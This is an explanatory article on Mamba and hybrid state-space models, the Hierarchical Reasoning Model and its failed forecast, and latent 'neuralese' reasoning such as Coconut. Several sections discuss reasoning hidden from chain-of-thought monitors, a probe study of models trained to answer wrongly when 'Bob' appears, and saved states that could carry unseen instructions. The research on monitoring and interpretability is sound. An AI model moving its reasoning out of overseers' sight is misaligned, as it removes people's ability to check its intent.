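Here x is the input, h is the hidden state, h′ is its rate of change and y is the output. A sets how the state changes on its own, B sets how the input affects the state, and C maps the state to the output. As in a neural ODE, the state changes continuously, but this equation is linear, with no activation function.

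Text arrives as separate tokens (words or fragments of words), so the layer also needs a step size, Δ, which is the length of time for which each token acts on the state. The equation then becomes an update rule:

hₜ = Āhₜ₋₁ + B̄xₜ, where Ā = exp(ΔA) and B̄ = (ΔA)⁻¹(exp(ΔA) − I)ΔB

Suppose the state is a single number, A is −1, and B and C are 1. Then Ā is e^(−Δ) and B̄ is 1 − e^(−Δ), so the new state is a weighted average of the old state and the input. A step of Δ = 0.69 gives each half the weight. If the state is 0 and the input is 10, the state becomes 5. Ten irrelevant tokens, each with a value of 0, then halve it ten times, to about 0.005.

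With a fixed step, the influence of an input depends only on how long ago it arrived. That makes training fast, because a graphics processor can compute the outputs for a whole text as one convolution. But the layer can't retain an important word and ignore a filler word. Early state-space models did well on audio and other continuous signals but less well on text.

### Mamba's variable step

*Mamba* (Gu and Dao, 2023) removed this limitation by making Δ, B and C depend on the input. A stays fixed, but Ā varies with the input because it depends on Δ.

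In the example, a step of 4.6 for the number 10 gives the input 99% of the weight, and the state becomes 9.9. If the ten filler tokens each get a step of 0.01, the state keeps 99% of its value each time and ends at about 9.0. A later token with a value of 3 and a step of 4.6 would replace it with about 3.1. A large step therefore overwrites the memory and a small one preserves it, and training teaches the layer which tokens deserve which. Gu and Dao proved that in this one-number case the rule is the same as a standard gate in a recurrent network. The variable time constant of a liquid neuron has a similar effect. (*Mamba-3 Part 2*, a later post on Dao's website, admits that the actual code uses the simpler B̄ = ΔB, which has no firm theoretical basis but works in practice.)

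An ablation on a task called selective copying showed how much the change mattered. The model must reproduce certain tokens and ignore fillers scattered at random among them. An older state-space layer got 18.3% right, and making its parameters depend on the input raised this to 97.0%. The complete Mamba design scored 99.8% with the input-dependent layer and 56.4% with the older one. The evidence for routing in capsule networks had never been this clear.

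A variable step rules out the single long convolution, but training can still run in parallel. If one update turns h into a₁h + b₁ and the next multiplies by a₂ and adds b₂, applying both gives a₂a₁h + (a₂b₁ + b₂), which has the same form as a single update. The processor can so merge updates in pairs, then merge the pairs, instead of processing tokens one at a time.

Gu and Dao claimed that Mamba matched transformers twice its size. On standard tests, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, while transformers from the Pythia family averaged 59.1% with 2.8 billion and 61.7% with 6.9 billion. But Pythia used an older recipe. Mamba only equaled the strongest transformer recipe Gu and Dao knew of, in tests of models with up to about 1.3 billion parameters, though it was the first design without attention to do so.

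### The cost of a long answer

A transformer stores a key and a value for every earlier token and reads all of them to generate the next token, so each token takes more time and memory than the last. Mamba instead updates a state of fixed size. *Mamba-3 Part 1*, a post announcing the 2026 version, gives timings for models of about 1.5 billion parameters on one graphics processor. Each model processed 128 prompts at once and generated an answer of the same length for each.

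| Tokens in prompt and in answer | Transformer | Mamba-3 |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4.45 s | 4.39 s |
| 2,048 | 20.37 s | 17.57 s |
| 4,096 | 58.64 s | 35.11 s |
| 16,384 | 976.50 s | 140.61 s |

The text is four times as long in the last row as in the row before it. Mamba-3's processing time also quadruples, while the transformer's increases nearly seventeenfold. Mamba-3 saves time only when generating text. At 16,384 tokens, the transformer processed the prompt faster, in 12.17 seconds compared with 16.22 for Mamba-3.

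Efficient text generation matters more now than in 2023. *Mamba-3 Part 1* points out that reinforcement learning requires models to generate huge numbers of practice answers, and that coding agents have further increased demand for generated text. An architecture that made generation several times more efficient could speed up AI development without improving any single answer.

### Did interpretability research help to build Mamba?

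The alignment researcher Lawrence Chan posted notes on the Mamba paper to LessWrong and raised the awkward possibility that his own field's work may have contributed to the new architecture. Gu and Dao had motivated their design partly with induction heads, which researchers at Anthropic had studied in 2022 while trying to understand transformers. An induction head is an attention unit that continues a repeated pattern. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier in a text, the head helps the model predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears.

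Chan didn't think interpretability deserved much of the credit, since researchers had long studied how models do on toy tasks, but still called this work the strongest argument that interpretability research has concrete side effects on capabilities. Chan and a colleague had previously argued that such advances were very unlikely to improve leading models, and Chan now found that argument much weaker. Chan wrote "I don't know, tbh" about whether Mamba was a big deal.

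One person replied that the claim about interpretability was "a bit handwavy", because someone could easily have invented Mamba without interpretability. Gu's own account supports this. In a 2024 interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *The State Space Model Revolution, with Albert Gu*, he describes spending several months on an input-dependent version soon after the 2020 paper HiPPO. The main obstacle was the engineering problem of computing it efficiently. The central idea therefore predates the work on induction heads by about two years.

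There is better evidence that interpretability research influenced a smaller part of Mamba's design, the short convolution that mixes neighbouring tokens before they reach the state-space layer. *Mamba-3 Part 1* traces one early version of this component to Anthropic's work on induction heads, although another recurrent design, RWKV-4, had a version too. Most fast recurrent designs now include one, but Mamba-3 drops it as a separate part with no loss of quality. If this is the strongest argument that interpretability research speeds up AI, it is fairly weak and gives little reason to keep such research secret.

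### Could Mamba reason out of sight?

A recurrent network passes information from token to token in a hidden state that doesn't appear in its text, which could be a problem for anyone who relies on reading a model's chain of thought. In an LSTM, each update applies a nonlinear function to the result of the previous one, so processing a thousand tokens allows a thousand successive steps of hidden computation.

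Another commenter pointed out in reply to Chan that Mamba gains little of this depth because its updates are linear in the state. A processor can merge a thousand linear updates into one with the same formula it uses to merge two. The commenter explained that nonlinear updates generally can't be merged this way, so a designer who wants more serial reasoning has to give up parallel training or accept other constraints.

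Each Mamba layer passes its state only to the same layer at the next token, so Mamba keeps the text bottleneck that Korbak and colleagues described in transformers. One commenter warned, though, that Mamba is structurally closer than a transformer to designs that could reason at greater depth. Mamba-3 moves slightly closer to such designs by letting the state rotate, which helps it track changing situations, but rotation is still a linear operation.

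### What a fixed memory loses

Gu and Dao trained a small Mamba model on the induction-head task with sequences of 256 tokens, and it then solved the task perfectly on sequences of more than a million tokens. No other design they tried worked beyond twice its training length. A reply to Chan called the graph of these results "a bit cherry picked/misleading". The task requires the model to store very little information, and a model with a limited state can't copy an unlimited amount of text.

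Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, turned this objection into a theorem. If a model's memory can be in S different states and it must copy a random string of L symbols from an alphabet of D, then:

probability of error > 1 − S/D^L

If a state-space model's memory holds 10 bits, it has 1,024 possible states, but there are about a million possible texts of 20 random bits. Any two texts that leave the memory in the same state produce the same output, so the model can copy at most 1,024 of these texts correctly, or about one in a thousand. A transformer avoids this problem because it keeps the whole text. Jelassi and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer can find where the last few symbols occurred before and copy whatever came next.

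Real models have much larger memories. A state of 1,000 ordinary 32-bit numbers has room for at least 2,000 tokens, so the theorem doesn't explain failures on short texts. Trained models do worse than the theorem allows, however. Jelassi and colleagues trained models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters, and the transformers needed a hundredth as many examples as Mamba. When the training strings had at most 50 letters, Mamba's accuracy fell to zero almost as soon as the test strings were longer, while the transformers' declined gradually. Pythia transformers were also much better than Mamba models of similar size at finding a number in a phone book included in the prompt, even though the Mamba models predicted ordinary text better, so an average score for predicting text can hide this kind of weakness.

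*An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024), a larger test from NVIDIA, compared models of about 8 billion parameters trained on the same data. Mamba's creators, Gu and Dao, were among the co-authors, which makes the unflattering results more convincing. MMLU is a set of exam questions with four options each, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Training tokens | MMLU, with five worked examples | Average of five other tests |
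|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 1.1 trillion | 46.3% | 67.9% |
| Mamba | 1.1 trillion | 28.0% | 68.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 1.1 trillion | 29.2% | 68.6% |
| Transformer | 3.5 trillion | 50.1% | 68.1% |
| Mamba-2 | 3.5 trillion | 48.7% | 70.6% |

Mamba-2 is a simplified version of Mamba that trains much faster. With more data it nearly caught up on MMLU, so the first gap was partly due to limited training data. Mamba-2 still struggled with the phone-book task even after longer training.

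Waleffe and colleagues then built a hybrid with 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 multilayer perceptrons and only four attention layers. It beat the transformer on all 12 standard tests, by 2.65 points on average, and they predicted it would generate text up to eight times as fast. A version adapted to long texts looked up entries perfectly in phone books of more than 150,000 tokens. The long-text hybrids matched or beat the transformer on average across 23 long-text tasks, but they still had trouble with three tasks that required combining several documents.

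The objection about memory was therefore correct for pure state-space models but mattered much less for models with a few attention layers. Another reply to Chan had already suggested that even a small window of attention might fix many recurrent designs, and that Mamba's success without attention might be less important than it looked.

### Hybrids in use

The podcaster Nathan Labenz reacted to Mamba faster and more confidently than Chan. In December 2023 Labenz recorded *Emergency Pod*, a two-hour monologue on the design with a closing chapter on safety and interpretability. When interviewing Gu the following year, Labenz recalled declaring that the transformer era was over and an era of mixed architectures had begun. *AGI will be made of heterogeneous components*, a LessWrong post from soon after the monologue, reports a milder version of the prediction, that the "Transformer+" era had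 begun.

The milder version has held up better. Released hybrids include NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, IBM's Granite-H and Google's RecurrentGemma. Nemotron-H closely follows the recipe from NVIDIA's 2024 experiment. Of its 28 layers that move information between tokens, only four use attention and the other 24 are recurrent. Language models have therefore partly adopted state-space layers, which never happened with capsules, liquid networks or KANs.

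Mamba's developers no longer expect it to replace attention. *Mamba-3 Part 1* reports that Mamba-3 is more accurate than Mamba-2 but still worse than a transformer at retrieving details, and predicts that language models will mostly use layers like Mamba-3's alongside attention. Liquid AI's choice of short convolutions for LFM2 showed that state-space layers aren't always the best ones to combine with attention. The companies with the most capable models generally don't publish their full designs, so outsiders can't tell how widely they use state-space layers.

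### Long memories and long-term goals

In *Mamba Explained*, published in The Gradient in 2024, research scientist Kola Ayonrinde thought Mamba would bring back earlier safety worries about AI agents. Researchers had once expected the first very capable AI systems to be agents that learned by playing against themselves. Ayonrinde considered language models much safer because they aren't trained to have long-term goals. A transformer limited to 8,000 tokens also can't retain information long enough for most worries about agents to apply, but Mamba might let an agent retain information for as long as it operates.

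Concerns about agents with long-term goals did return, but there is little sign that state-space models were responsible. Developers extended the transformer's memory too. Waleffe and colleagues, for example, adapted their ordinary transformer to texts of 32,000 tokens to compare it with a Mamba-transformer hybrid. Mamba also compresses what it has read into a summary that loses detail, so it may not help an agent that must remember an exact instruction from last week. A longer memory helps a system pursue a goal, but whether the system has that goal depends on training, and reinforcement learning can reward long-term success in any architecture.

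Ayonrinde also imagined people sharing saved states. Someone could run a model over twenty physics textbooks and share the resulting state, which others could load instead of running their own models over the books. This would be convenient, but a saved state is a block of numbers, so users couldn't check it for unwanted instructions as easily as they could check a written prompt.

### Did interpretability tools still work?

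*A short project on Mamba grokking and interpretability*, a LessWrong post about some 20 hours of spare-time work, expressed a common fear. It described "a giant gap between capabilities and safety", because nearly all interpretability methods had been developed for transformers, which now had a serious competitor. Ayonrinde was less worried and expected most experiments that remove parts of a network to work on Mamba too. Tracing information between words would be harder, though, because attention moves it directly from one position to another, while Mamba passes it through the hidden state.

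Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, tested three methods on Mamba and RWKV. The first, steering, adds a vector to the network's internal activity to encourage or discourage a behaviour. In Mamba, it changed the probability of answers expressing a survival instinct by at most 0.15. The largest effect in a transformer of similar size, trained on the same text, was 0.2, for a different behaviour. They could also steer through the recurrent state, which a transformer doesn't have. Adding a vector for "use French" to RWKV's state made it answer in French when asked in English for a story about dogs.

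The second method, the tuned lens, translates the activity in each layer into a guess at the next token. As in transformers, the guesses improved steadily from layer to layer. The method carries over because each Mamba layer, like a transformer layer, adds its result to a running vector. Many interpretability tools read or edit that vector and don't depend on how a layer computes its result.

The third experiment is closest to a safety problem. Paulo and colleagues trained models to answer wrongly when "Bob" appeared in the prompt and correctly when "Alice" did. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, on easy questions with Alice and tested whether the probes could find the true answer to hard questions with Bob. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, one standard kind of probe averaged 0.76 for Mamba and 0.69 for the transformer. A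 detector for the switch to Bob's behaviour scored slightly lower on Mamba (0.79) than on the transformer (0.84). On two arithmetic tasks, the probes were close to guessing for both designs, so the method's limits also apply to Mamba.

Researchers look for circuits to explain how a network arrives at an answer, which those methods don't do. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024) adapted existing techniques to a well-known test in which the model reads that Shelby and Emma had fun at school and that Shelby gave an apple to someone, and must supply "Emma". They reverse-engineered part of Mamba's circuit for this task.

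Mamba has something like the attention maps that researchers use to trace information in transformers. In the one-number example, the number 10 enters with a weight of 0.99 and loses about 1% at each filler token, so its weight is about 0.90 ten tokens later. Anyone who knows the step sizes can calculate this exactly. According to the project page of *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, Ali, Zimerman and Wolf used the same idea in 2024 to draw heatmaps of which tokens influence which. However, each number in the layer's vector has its own map, so there are many maps to read.

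Some researchers still find state-space models harder to work with than transformers. *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (Mohan, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes them as hard to interpret and steer because they lack distinct attention heads. But it also reports that information in Mamba flows through a small number of dominant patterns of activity, which researchers can focus on.

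Hybrids are now the more important case. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) tested twelve hybrids and transformers on questions that take two steps to answer. For example, if a story says that the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the office, a model asked where the ball is must first work out "Alice" and then find where she is. Kale and colleagues copied the model's internal vector at the last token of this story into a second story, which asked about a pen and put Alice in the garden. The model became more likely to answer "garden", so the vector had carried the name the model had worked out but not written, as well as any finished answer. When they put Alice in other places in the second story, her new location ranked first among seven candidates 86% of the time in Nemotron-H and 71% in Granite-H, compared with 14% by chance.

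In the hybrid models that Kale and colleagues studied, recurrent layers carried the name forward and attention layers mostly used it to look up the place. In Nemotron-H, the four attention layers accounted for 95% of this lookup on one version of the task. But in four of the seven hybrids tested for this, recurrent layers after the last attention layer could also look up facts in their own memory. Writing a different fact into that memory multiplied the odds of the matching answer by 1.3 to 2.7. Neither architecture nor training explained which hybrids did this, so someone who inspected only the attention layers could miss part of how a model reached its answer.

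In their discussion, Labenz and Gu hoped for systems with several hidden states, each with its own role. Gu thought such systems might perform better and be easier to interpret. Roles are less clearly divided in today's hybrids. Of the recurrent layers that Kale and colleagues tested, Granite-H used mainly one to carry the name, while Nemotron-H used several, so researchers have to work out the roles again for each model.

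## What happened to the alarm over the Hierarchical Reasoning Model?

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a small network that solves puzzles by repeatedly revising its answer. Sapient Intelligence, an AI company in Singapore, announced it in June 2025 and reported that it beat much larger language models on a well-known test of abstract reasoning. A LessWrong user then warned that a small model of this kind would probably match the language ability of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, before February 2026. No such model appears to have arrived by then. The organisation that runs the reasoning test had meanwhile found that an ordinary transformer did almost as well when used in place of HRM.

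### Two modules and an outer loop

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, took the idea from the brain, where some regions work on longer timescales than others. HRM has two modules, each a four-layer transformer with its own hidden state. The designers intended the fast module to handle details and the slow one to plan. The modules update their states like this:

fast state ← F(fast state, slow state, puzzle)

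slow state ← S(slow state, fast state)

To solve a puzzle, the model takes these steps:

1. The fast module updates its state twice while the slow state stays fixed. The slow module then updates once.
2. Both modules repeat this, which makes six updates in all.
3. The network converts the slow state into an answer. It also computes one score for stopping and one for continuing.
4. If continuing has the higher score, the model makes another pass from its current states, up to a limit of 16 passes.

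The repeated passes are the outer loop. After 16 passes, the puzzle has gone through 4 × 6 × 16 = 384 layers, although the model has only eight.

During training, the network gets a correction after every pass, covering only each module's last update in that pass. This saves a lot of memory. The stopping score is trained on whether the answer was right. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, explains that stopping early mainly saves training time, because training can move on from puzzles the model has already solved. In tests, the model uses all 16 passes.

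### What the 40% measured

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for AI. Each puzzle has two or three pairs of "before" and "after" grids, and the solver gets two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles test whether a system can pick up an unfamiliar rule from a few examples.

Wang and colleagues reported that HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1 with 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5% and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 scored 21.2%. On the harder ARC-AGI-2, HRM scored 5.0%.

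The figure of 1,000 examples does not include those made by augmentation, in which Sapient's researchers rotated, flipped, shifted and recoloured the grids to make up to 1,000 variants of each task. For each test grid, the model solved 1,000 variants, reversed the changes and submitted the two most common answers. The paper's abstract also describes HRM as nearly perfect on hard Sudoku puzzles and large mazes. With 1,000 examples, it solved 55.0% of the Sudoku puzzles and 74.5% of the mazes, which is still impressive, since the language models solved none. The nearly perfect Sudoku results came from training on about 3.8 million examples.

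A person solving an ARC task looks at the example pairs and then at the new grid, but HRM receives only the new grid and a puzzle embedding, a learned vector that identifies the task and the variant. HRM has to learn during training which rule goes with which vector, so its training data must include the example pairs of the tasks it will be tested on. This isn't cheating, because the answers to the test grids stay hidden, but it means that HRM can't attempt a task it hasn't trained on. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* calls this a major limitation.

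### A 75% forecast

In *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, the LessWrong user testingthewaters gave a probability of about 75% to a set of four developments before 1 February 2026, roughly six months away:

- Someone would release a new model that didn't adapt a pretrained transformer or learn by imitating a larger model.
- The model would continue, or take inspiration from, work on HRM and a few related designs.
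- Its language ability would equal or surpass GPT-4's.
- It would have at least ten times fewer parameters than GPT-4.

The forecaster expected the model to come from a small company such as Sapient and to keep updating its weights as it ran, so that it could take effectively unlimited text into account. HRM was an odd candidate, given that it needs more training before it can attempt a single new puzzle.

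The main argument for alarm was HRM's efficiency. The forecaster estimated that HRM had about 3,700 times fewer parameters than o3-mini-high, yet it still performed better. Even an advantage that levelled off well below that would amount to "an entirely new paradigm". The post also cited the human brain as proof that efficient continuous learning was possible. It urged safety researchers to shift some effort from language models to such designs.

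One commenter, who favoured international regulation, pointed out that governments would probably enforce limits on AI by controlling hardware, which would be much harder if powerful AI needed far less computation. Commenters also worried that people couldn't read HRM's reasoning, because the model works in hidden states and writes no chain of thought.

### The replies

One commenter gave the forecast a 10% chance because they thought the time was too short. Another reader set up a prediction market, which stood at 12% and then at 9%. A third commenter gave about a 1% chance to a different claim, that a new architecture would surpass transformers within two years.

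The market's question was narrower than the forecast. Manifold's *Will a GPT-4 level efficient HRM based language model be released* (2025) required a model based primarily on HRM, with fewer than 100 billion parameters, that beat GPT-4 on at least half of the benchmarks both had taken. A model inspired by a related design could have met the forecast's terms but not the market's. The 84 traders also used play money, and one LessWrong user warned that prices this low aren't precise, since betting against an unlikely event ties up funds for a small gain. Still, neither problem comes close to explaining the gap between 9% and 75%.

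The forecast was easier to satisfy than it looked. A commenter noted that ordinary open models with about 70 billion parameters were already roughly as good as the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion. Whether the forecast came true therefore depended almost entirely on what counted as "inspired by" this research.

The best objection to the comparison with o3-mini-high was that HRM was specialised, so its small size was little evidence of how large a general version would need to be. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, was just as specialised and had about as many parameters, perhaps 23 million, when trained to play Go. Its network was a plain ResNet, yet nobody concluded that ResNets could match a language model at a tiny fraction of the size. The forecaster agreed that 27 million parameters were too few for language, but expected a scaled-up HRM to match leading models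 at a tenth to a hundredth of their size.

Others pointed out that HRM had produced no results in language, mathematics or programming. Sapient would presumably have turned it into a language model before publishing if that had been easy. Someone else asked how often promising new architectures scale and work on new tasks. The post had included no such base rate, a serious omission for a 75% forecast.

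A commenter who had read the code noticed that HRM trained on the evaluation tasks' examples. An earlier method that also did this, training a small network from scratch on one puzzle at a time, had already reached 20%, so the commenter didn't find HRM's 40% "earth-shattering". A second commenter thought the paper's long passages on the brain made a fairly standard method seem new. They suggested understanding a design well enough to program it before believing its results, but still wanted more alignment researchers to study small recurrent models in case someone worked out how to scale them.

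One reader argued that anyone who expects an architecture to be much more efficient shouldn't talk about it publicly. The forecaster replied that every design in the post was already well known. That was a reasonable defence, since posts about HRM on X had drawn more than four million views.

### ARC Prize's tests

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested HRM on 100 ARC-AGI-1 tasks that it keeps off the internet. HRM scored 32%, compared with about 41% on the public tasks. The two sets may differ in difficulty, and with only 100 tasks, chance can easily raise or lower a score by five points. ARC Prize would have expected something like 10% or less if HRM had overfitted to the public tasks, and it called 32% impressive for such a small model.

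On 120 hidden ARC-AGI-2 tasks, HRM scored 2%, which is two or three tasks. ARC Prize did not consider this meaningful progress.

The researchers then ran the ablations that the original paper lacked. First they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size and left everything else alone. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five points of HRM. HRM also used more computation, which may explain part of the remaining gap. Wang and colleagues had reported a much bigger gap, with their own transformer scoring 21.0%, but they had changed the modules and added the outer loop at the same time.

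The loop mattered far more. Allowing a second pass raised the score by 13 points, and eight passes doubled it. On ARC tasks, most of this benefit came from using the loop during training, and extra passes at test time added less. When limited to a single pass at test time, a model trained with up to 16 passes scored over 15 points more than a model trained with one. Learned halting changed the score by only a few points compared with always using 16 passes.

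The original training data covered 960 tasks, including the 400 evaluation tasks. When ARC Prize trained HRM on the examples from those 400 alone, it still scored 31%. Most of its performance therefore came from fitting the rules of the test tasks themselves, rather than from skills learned on other tasks. ARC Prize suspected that training on one task at a time would lower the score to about 21%, matching the earlier method that a LessWrong commenter had mentioned, but did not have time to check. Augmentation was essential, though 300 variants of each task worked nearly as well as 1,000.

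Other groups reached similar conclusions about the two modules. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) found that a single eight-layer module did about as well as the original pair. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared HRM with other designs over 16 passes. HRM and two kinds of recurrent transformer made steadily fewer errors, while a plain transformer continued to get more than 30 cells wrong. So repetition at test time can clearly help on some puzzles, but this benefit doesn't require separate planner and worker modules.

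After ARC Prize published its analysis, the forecaster, replying to a commenter's question, said the predictions now seemed less likely to come true. They cited the analysis and the strong performance of GPT-5, a conventional language model, on tests of AI agents, but did not give a new probability. They still thought this line of research could produce surprises, whatever happened to HRM itself.

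### A smaller model without the hierarchy

In October 2025, Samsung researcher Jolicoeur-Martineau presented the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two modules with one two-layer network. Jolicoeur-Martineau interprets HRM's slow state as the current answer and its fast state as a scratchpad. TRM updates the scratchpad six times, uses it to revise the answer, and repeats.

The table gives the percentage of puzzles solved. All the ARC scores are for public tasks.

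| Model | Parameters | Sudoku | Mazes | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, one pass | 27 million | 0 | 0 | 21.0 | 0 |
| HRM | 27 million | 55.0 | 74.5 | 40.3 | 5.0 |
| TRM with attention | 7 million | 74.7 | 85.3 | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| TRM without attention | 5 million (Sudoku), 19 million (others) | 87.4 | 0 | 29.6 | 2.4 |

The ablations on Sudoku show where the improvement came from. Accuracy fell from 87.4% to 82.4% with two separate networks, and to 56.5% when training corrected only the last two updates, as HRM does. Wang and colleagues had justified that shortcut with a theorem that applies when the states have stopped changing, but Jolicoeur-Martineau pointed out that HRM's states were still changing when training used the shortcut. A feature that HRM's designers had presented as efficient and biologically plausible was therefore probably reducing its accuracy.

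TRM beat HRM within months at a quarter of its size, but this is weak support for the forecast. A general-purpose model would need to improve with size and cope with many kinds of problem. Adding layers made TRM worse, because it overfitted the small training sets, and the version that was best at Sudoku couldn't solve a single maze. TRM also gives only one fixed answer to each question, whereas a language model has to choose among many reasonable continuations. A large language model, Grok 4, had already scored 66.7% on ARC-AGI-1.

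Ge and Liao, two of the MIT researchers who had tested HRM, compare this repeated revision to the way diffusion models gradually remove noise (*Can a Neural Network Think Before It Speaks?*, 2026). Learning to improve an answer is easier than learning to produce a correct one from scratch, and the network can repeat the improvement as often as necessary. This explains the results more simply than the analogy with the brain does.

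### The deadline

*2025 in AI predictions*, a LessWrong review of forecasts, marked the prediction false in early January 2026. The forecaster objected that the deadline was still a month away. But the closest candidate they could offer was a method that keeps training a model on the text it reads, and they were unsure how well it would scale to GPT-4's level.

No model released by 1 February appears to have met all four conditions. Ge and Liao's 2 March survey still described results only on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI, and listed language as an open question. The forecast therefore failed, and the commenters who gave it about a 10% chance had judged HRM's prospects better.

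### Sapient's language model

Sapient did go on to build a language model, the one-billion-parameter HRM-Text, which it announced on 18 May, three and a half months after the deadline (Sapient Intelligence, 2026). *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training took 46 hours on 16 graphics processors and cost about $1,500. The model needed new techniques to keep the repeated updates stable, and it leaves out learned halting.

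HRM-Text, a small company's direct continuation of the HRM design, was trained from random weights and was far smaller than GPT-4. It did not match GPT-4's ability, scoring 60.7% on MMLU (exam questions) and 84.5% on GSM8K (school mathematics problems), compared with the 86.4% and 92.0% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 in 2023. It also does not learn continuously and can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time.

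The efficiency claims are still striking. HRM-Text competed with open models of two to seven billion parameters that had used an estimated 96 to 432 times as much computation. But Sapient had changed the training as well as the architecture. HRM-Text trained only on questions and answers instead of raw text, and learned to predict only the answers. Each word in a question could also draw information from later words as well as earlier ones. The next table shows the results of adding these changes one at a time to a one-billion-parameter transformer, with the same computation in each row.

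| Architecture and training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, predicts questions and answers | 40.55% | 48.37% |
| Transformer, predicts answers only | 47.72% | 69.75% |
| Same, and reads each question as a whole | 53.15% | 75.06% |
| HRM, with both changes | 60.73% | 84.53% |

The two changes to training added 12.6 points on MMLU, and the switch to HRM added 7.6. A transformer with three billion parameters and about the same computation scored 56.67%, which cuts HRM's lead to about four points. On GSM8K, the small transformer in the third row came within three points of Llama 3.2 3B, a Meta model that used about 160 times as much computation. Most of the saving therefore can't be due to HRM. The architecture seems to help, but by much less than the headline figure of 432 suggests.

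The two modules may be more useful for language than they were for puzzles. At 0.6 billion parameters, HRM did about as well on mathematics as a TRM-style model with half the computation, because each HRM update uses only half of the model's weights. The one-billion-parameter TRM was unstable in training, although it also made fewer updates.

These are all Sapient's own results, produced with co-authors at MIT. The researchers checked whether test questions had leaked into the training data and found a significant effect on only one benchmark, DROP, where the score on clean questions was 81.1% instead of 82.2%. No independent group appears to have published a test of HRM-Text. Users have started threads on the Hugging Face page for *HRM-Text-1B* with titles such as "Hrm can't calculate 2+2" and "Amazing sometimes, simple errors other times", but a few complaints aren't an evaluation, especially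 as Sapient labels the model as unsuited to chat. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) describes a separate attempt to put HRM's loop into a small language model, so it doesn't test Sapient's results either.

Wang and colleagues also stripped part of the training data of the long reasoning passages that other AI models had written. They wanted HRM-Text to rely on its internal computation instead of written steps. The model can still produce a short chain of thought, but its designers were deliberately moving more of the reasoning to where people can't read it.

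## Will language models stop reasoning in readable text?

People can check a language model's chain of thought for signs of bad intent. Latent reasoning would replace some or all of that text with vectors. Researchers at Meta demonstrated one way to do this in December 2024 with a very small model, but in later tests the vectors did almost nothing on the task where the method had looked best. As of December 2026, no leading developer appears to have announced a model that reasons mainly in vectors. However, many safety researchers were alarmed in September by a report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra runs some of its layers several times for each word. Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, but OpenAI's chief scientist attributes the general decline in monitorability to causes other than architecture.

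### Replacing words with vectors

At each step, an ordinary language model turns the vector from its last layer into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, then picks one token. That token's embedding, the vector that represents it, becomes the next input. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut (short for "Chain of Continuous Thought"), a method that skips the choice of token and feeds the last layer's vector straight back in as the next input. A marker after the question switches the model into this latent mode, and another switches it back to text for the answer.

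A vector can carry far more information than a token. Hao and colleagues used GPT-2, a 2019 language model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each token carries at most log₂ 50,257, or about 15.6 bits. The smallest GPT-2 has vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, one vector can hold 12,288 bits, nearly 800 times as many. *Reflections on Neuralese*, a LessWrong post that makes the same comparison, says real models are unlikely to get close to the theoretical ratio.

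GPT-2 had not been trained to use its own output vectors as input, so Hao and colleagues trained it to do so in stages. Suppose a worked solution reads 3 × 4 = 12, then 12 + 5 = 17, then 17 × 2 = 34.

1. The model learns to write all three steps and the answer.
2. Two vectors take the place of the first step, and the model learns to write the other two steps and the answer.
3. Four vectors replace the first two steps, and then six replace all three.
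4. The model keeps its six vectors, and the researchers delete any steps left over from longer solutions.

Training scores only the text that remains, so it rewards a vector for helping to predict later text, whether or not the vector summarises the step it replaced. The model must also compute the vectors in order. Six vectors therefore take seven passes through the network, and training loses much of the parallelism that makes transformers fast.

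The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K (school mathematics) and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles are about which invented categories things belong to, such as whether Rex is a blicket or a gorple. Hao and colleagues created ProsQA for the paper and included many false trails to test planning.

| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
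| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without staged training | 14.4 | 52.4 | 76.1 |
| Staged training, identical "pause" tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Staged training, nothing in place of the deleted steps | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |

Coconut scored almost nine points lower than written reasoning on GSM8K, the only one of the three tests that resembles ordinary problems, although it generated about a third as many tokens. It scored much higher than written reasoning on ProsQA, but written reasoning barely helped GPT-2 on that test, so it was a weak baseline.

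### Did the vectors do the reasoning?

A pause token is the same every time, so it can't carry information from one step to the next. Yet on ProsQA, pause tokens did about as well as vectors, and deleting the steps without replacing them lowered the score by only 1.5 points. Almost all of the gain came from the staged training. On GSM8K, however, vectors scored ten points higher than pause tokens.

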